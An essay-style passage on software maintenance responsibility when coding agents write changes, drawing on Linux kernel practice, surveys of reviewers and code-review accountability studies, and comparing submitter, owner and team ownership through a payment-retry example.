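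*Followthrough*, Corbet's 2008 guide in the Linux kernel documentation, expects authors to keep working on a change after it is merged. They should answer other developers' questions, fix regressions (faults in something that used to work) as soon as possible, and then deal with ordinary bugs. If the author can't or won't fix a regression and nobody else does, the project will almost certainly remove the change before the kernel is released. More bug reports may arrive when Linux distributions pick up a release that contains the change. Kernel developers also remember authors who lose interest, and assume that they won't maintain their next change either. The guide sets no such duties for reviewers, and remarks that reviewing kernel code brings little of the lasting fame that writing it does.

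Authors therefore had both the knowledge and a reason to look after their code. A coding agent has no reputation in the project to protect, and its knowledge of why it wrote the code may disappear when the session ends. If GitHub's Copilot wrote the retry change, the blame command shows Copilot as the author, and the engineer has to open the full commit message to find who requested the work.

Agents can still do much of the upkeep. A new session can read the retry code, reproduce the double charge and write a repair, no matter who or what wrote the original. This weakens the case for going back to the author. But a person or an automation has to start the agent, and someone has to judge its repair, since the simplest fix to the retry code would break retries of declined cards. Increasingly, people's part in upkeep is to notice that something is wrong and decide what the code should do instead.

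### Effort as a sign that someone will stay

In March 2026, Corbet described a newcomer who sent kernel developers a large set of machine-generated patches that were supposed to fill in the kernel's memory-management documentation. A few reviewers asked sharp questions, which the newcomer still hadn't answered more than a week after the patches arrived.

Corbet argued that someone who had produced that many pages would once have cared enough to make at least a minimal attempt to defend them. He said that getting code into the kernel is hard partly as an "are you serious?" test, because developers worry that a submitter won't stay to maintain what they contribute. Writing the pages by hand took weeks, so few people did it without some interest in the subject, and they learned about it as they wrote. With an agent, a person can produce the same number of pages in an afternoon and lose almost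 nothing by abandoning them. Corbet doubted that such submitters could maintain code they hadn't written and probably didn't understand, or would care enough to try.

The test worked in this case, since the reviewers' questions exposed the newcomer's lack of interest before anyone merged the patches. A submitter who passes it and then disappears would do more harm. Passing has also become easier. Corbet had heard from maintainers who discovered that a contributor was relaying their questions to a language model and sending back its answers. One person who replied to his post had questioned whether a patch applied to their software and received a gushing, chatbot-style apology.

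Unreliable contributors existed before agents did. Another reply described people who sent barely working patches without tests, and said that someone else would ask a few months later why nobody had merged them. Corbet's account also covers only one case, and some newcomers go quiet because sharp questions discourage them. But his argument assumes only that effort was some evidence of commitment, not that human authors were reliable, and an agent removes most of that effort.

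The memory-management developers soon changed their rules. In April, Hildenbrand (2026), in *[PATCH] docs/mm* proposed a note warning that the developers would reject, "without further comment", machine-generated documentation from contributors unfamiliar with the details, because it shifts the real work onto reviewers. At least seven developers replied with an Acked-by and one with a Reviewed-by. The commit record, *docs/mm* (Hildenbrand, 2026), dates from 23 June. The note doesn't forbid experts from using a language model. Hildenbrand also asks new contributors to contact the maintainers early, which lets the maintainers judge a person's commitment before there is a lot of text to review.

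### What reviewers want to know about upkeep

Many reviewers elsewhere also ask who will look after a change. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 respondents which stricter conditions they apply before reviewing an AI-written change, and what makes them postpone or skip such a review. They could choose several answers to each question.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
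|---|---|
| **Conditions for starting a review** | |
| The automated tests or checks pass | 66.5% |
| The description or intent is clear | 56.9% |
| There is evidence that a known person will maintain the code | 41.8% |
| The submitter states who owns the change | 32.2% |
| I apply the same criteria whoever wrote it | 19.2% |
| **Reasons to postpone or skip a review** | |
| The description is vague or generic AI text | 64.9% |
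| The change is very large and not clearly divided | 51.0% |
| Behaviour changes but there are no tests | 51.0% |
| The contributor hasn't answered earlier comments | 33.9% |

Fewer than half of the respondents ask for evidence that someone will maintain the change. Some may not need to ask, because a teammate submitted the change and will be available to look after it. Others may never think about it. The question covered only AI-written changes, so the answers don't show how often reviewers ask for this evidence when a person wrote the code.

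Reviewers don't put much trust in a newcomer's promise to keep contributing. When Rahman and colleagues asked what makes a newcomer's AI-written change credible, 82.4% of respondents rated a professional response to the first feedback as highly or extremely influential, and 81.2% rated good testing evidence that way. Only 21.3% did so for a stated intention to contribute more or become a maintainer. This is sensible, because anyone can state an intention, while answering a reviewer well usually requires some understanding of the change. But it means reviewers have to judge whether a change will be maintained from a few days of behaviour, and Corbet's examples suggest that a submitter can use a language model to produce some of that behaviour.

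Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work reviewers must do when a change looks complete but its purpose, scope, testing or ownership is unsettled. Suppose the retry change has a fluent description and forty passing tests, but no information about how the bank treats repeated requests or who will maintain the scheduler. The colleague reviewing it has to trace the identifier, question the submitter and look for a maintainer. One respondent thought it unfair for a reviewer to spend an hour because a tool had saved the author ten minutes.

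Technical debt makes later changes harder, whereas reviewability debt makes the review itself harder, through extra checking, repeated questions and delays. If the colleague gives up and approves the change with the question about ownership unanswered, the engineer who traces the double charge a year later has to answer it with less information. Rahman and colleagues derived the concept of reviewability debt from what respondents told them and didn't measure the hours involved, so nobody yet knows how large the debt is or how much of it remains after the merge.

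One proposed remedy is a "stewardship trace", a record of what a tool generated, what a person revised, how they tested it, which assumptions remain open and who will maintain the code. Disclosing that AI wrote the code covers only the first item. The open assumptions and the choice of maintainer matter most for upkeep.

### How peers come to share responsibility

An approver can also take on some unwritten responsibility. In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers about why they felt answerable for the quality of their code. The engineers mentioned personal standards, professional integrity, pride in good code and concern for their reputation, all of which apply mainly to the person who wrote the code.

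The researchers then ran four simulated reviews by video call, with 23 other participants in groups of five or six. In one group, junior developers reviewed a senior colleague's code. The other groups tested public feedback, reviews between teams, and complicated code. In the first hour, participants discussed short pieces of Python the researchers had prepared. In the second, they discussed ChatGPT's reviews of code the participants had brought.

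In the first hour, Alami and colleagues saw responsibility spread from the author to the group. Participants played down their pride so they could accept criticism, and both authors and reviewers tried to earn the others' respect. They increasingly spoke of "we" instead of "I". One participant said that a reviewer who approves a change is "also on the line at that point, not just the author". The approver shared responsibility with the author rather than taking it over.

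ChatGPT's reviews interrupted this process. Participants often praised the feedback, but they didn't feel answerable to a program that couldn't be answerable to them. One said that if a language model reviewed the code, "I'll be the only person responsible". Participants also complained that ChatGPT knew too little about the rest of the codebase. Better models have reduced that problem since the sessions in February 2024, but they still can't share responsibility for the code.

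*Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025) describes a similar change. Engineers who work with an AI reviewer still feel responsible, but to their own professional standards and no longer to their peers. A conscientious engineer may look after the code just as well, but the team has less reason to count on it.

Both studies concern AI reviewers, whereas a change written by an agent lacks a human author. An approver who says "I'm on the line too" assumes that someone else is already responsible, and that can only be the submitter. If the submitter regards the change as the agent's work and the approver regards it as the submitter's, neither may feel much responsibility for it.

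The simulations are limited evidence about upkeep. Alami and colleagues recruited participants through a freelancing site and assigned them roles for a two-hour session, after which nobody had to maintain anything. The participants described what they felt during a review, so the simulations could not show whether people who feel "on the line" then would repair the code months later.

### Three ways to assign the upkeep

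A team can decide in advance who will look after a change, and that choice affects what an approver has to find out before approving it.

| Who looks after the change | What the approver must establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The submitter | That the submitter understands the change and is likely to stay | The submitter leaves or has too many changes to remember |
| The owner who approved it | That they could repair it themselves | Owners become overloaded, or approve without learning the code |
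| The team | That the team has the knowledge and time to maintain it | Everyone expects somebody else to act |

Making the submitter responsible is closest to the old custom. GitHub holds anyone who commits AI-generated code responsible for it and expects them to understand what it does. The approver then mostly has to judge whether the submitter can look after the change. On the retry change, the colleague would ask the engineer to explain the identifier and check that the engineer isn't about to change teams, but wouldn't need to be able to repair the code.

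But if 15% of the company's engineers resign or change teams each year, the chance that the submitter is still on the team after three years is about 61% (0.85 cubed). Code that handles payments can easily last longer than that.

Submitters may also forget what they submitted. If a team of five merges ten agent-written changes a day, each engineer submits about 500 in a working year. An author who spent a week writing a change would probably remember some of it a year later, but an engineer who prompted an agent and read the result once may remember none of it. If someone asked that engineer about the line that creates a new identifier, they would have to investigate it like anyone else.

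As a last resort, kernel maintainers can remove code whose author has gone. This works best soon after the merge. Once the payment company has built refunds on top of the retry code, removing the retry code would break refunds too.

Under the second arrangement, the owner who approves a change also maintains it after the merge. Many small open-source projects have always worked like this. According to one reply to Corbet, most projects can't offer the career opportunities the kernel can, so contributors come and go and the maintainer has to maintain the code they leave behind, whether or not AI wrote it.

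This was manageable for maintainers partly because occasional contributors didn't contribute much code. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Pinto and colleagues, which found that casual contributors were almost half of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.73% of commits. If agents let each of them submit ten times as much, and maintainers accepted it all, their share of commits would rise to about 15%. Maintainers would then have to look after a substantial part of the codebase submitted by people they might never hear from again.

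This arrangement requires the most of approvers, because they must understand a change well enough to repair it. An owner who relies on the first reviewer's reading, as Google allows, doesn't understand the change that well when approving it. The payment company would have to give its owners hours to study each large change, or accept that they will learn the code only when it breaks.

Owners who take the duty seriously have a good reason to reject changes. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study by Afroz and colleagues of 294 projects, in which the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Projects may be rejecting more poor work, or declining to maintain decent work from strangers. Refusing is often the right decision for a volunteer maintainer. In a company, an owner who refuses too often becomes an obstacle, and colleagues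 will press for quick approvals, which again leaves code with owners who don't know it.

The third arrangement gives the change to a team, so that maintenance continues when a member leaves. Google tells its authors that changes belong to the team, and Alami and colleagues recommend that organisations use review to encourage shared ownership. An approver who accepts a change for a team commits other people's time as well as their own, so the colleague should ask whether the bank-links team knows about the retry code and has agreed to maintain it. Neither the diff nor the tests will show this.

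Shared ownership works if knowledge of the code is shared too. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues list knowledge transfer and shared ownership among the established benefits of review, and warn that these benefits are at risk when a language model writes the code. When a person writes a change and a colleague reviews it properly, at least two team members know something about it, but if an agent writes the change and both the submitter and the approver skim it, nobody on the team knows the code, even though the team owns it.

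Reviewers may also be training fewer future maintainers. In 57% of the 128 usable answers Rahman and colleagues received about differences in effort, respondents said they put more into a review when they could see that the contributor had worked hard. Some had stopped writing educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output. That saves time if the contributor was only passing comments to an agent, but the project may lose a long-term maintainer if the contributor wanted to learn.

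A team can also fail to act because each member assumes another will. The bug report about the double charge may reach a shared inbox, where the platform engineers think it concerns the bank connection and the bank-links engineers think it concerns the scheduler. A rota solves this by making one person responsible for incoming faults each week. That person doesn't have to know the retry code, but needs to find someone who does.

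The payment company should have the bank-links team maintain the retry change, name the submitter as the first person to ask about it, and approve it only when a second engineer could repair it. If the two engineers leave independently at the rate assumed above, the chance that at least one is still there after three years is about 85%, compared with 61% for one engineer. The colleague's approval could then include, for example, "bank-links has agreed to maintain this, and I could repair the identifier code if the submitter left". A colleague who can't truthfully write the second half can still approve the change, but before the submitter leaves, the company should find someone else who could repair the code.
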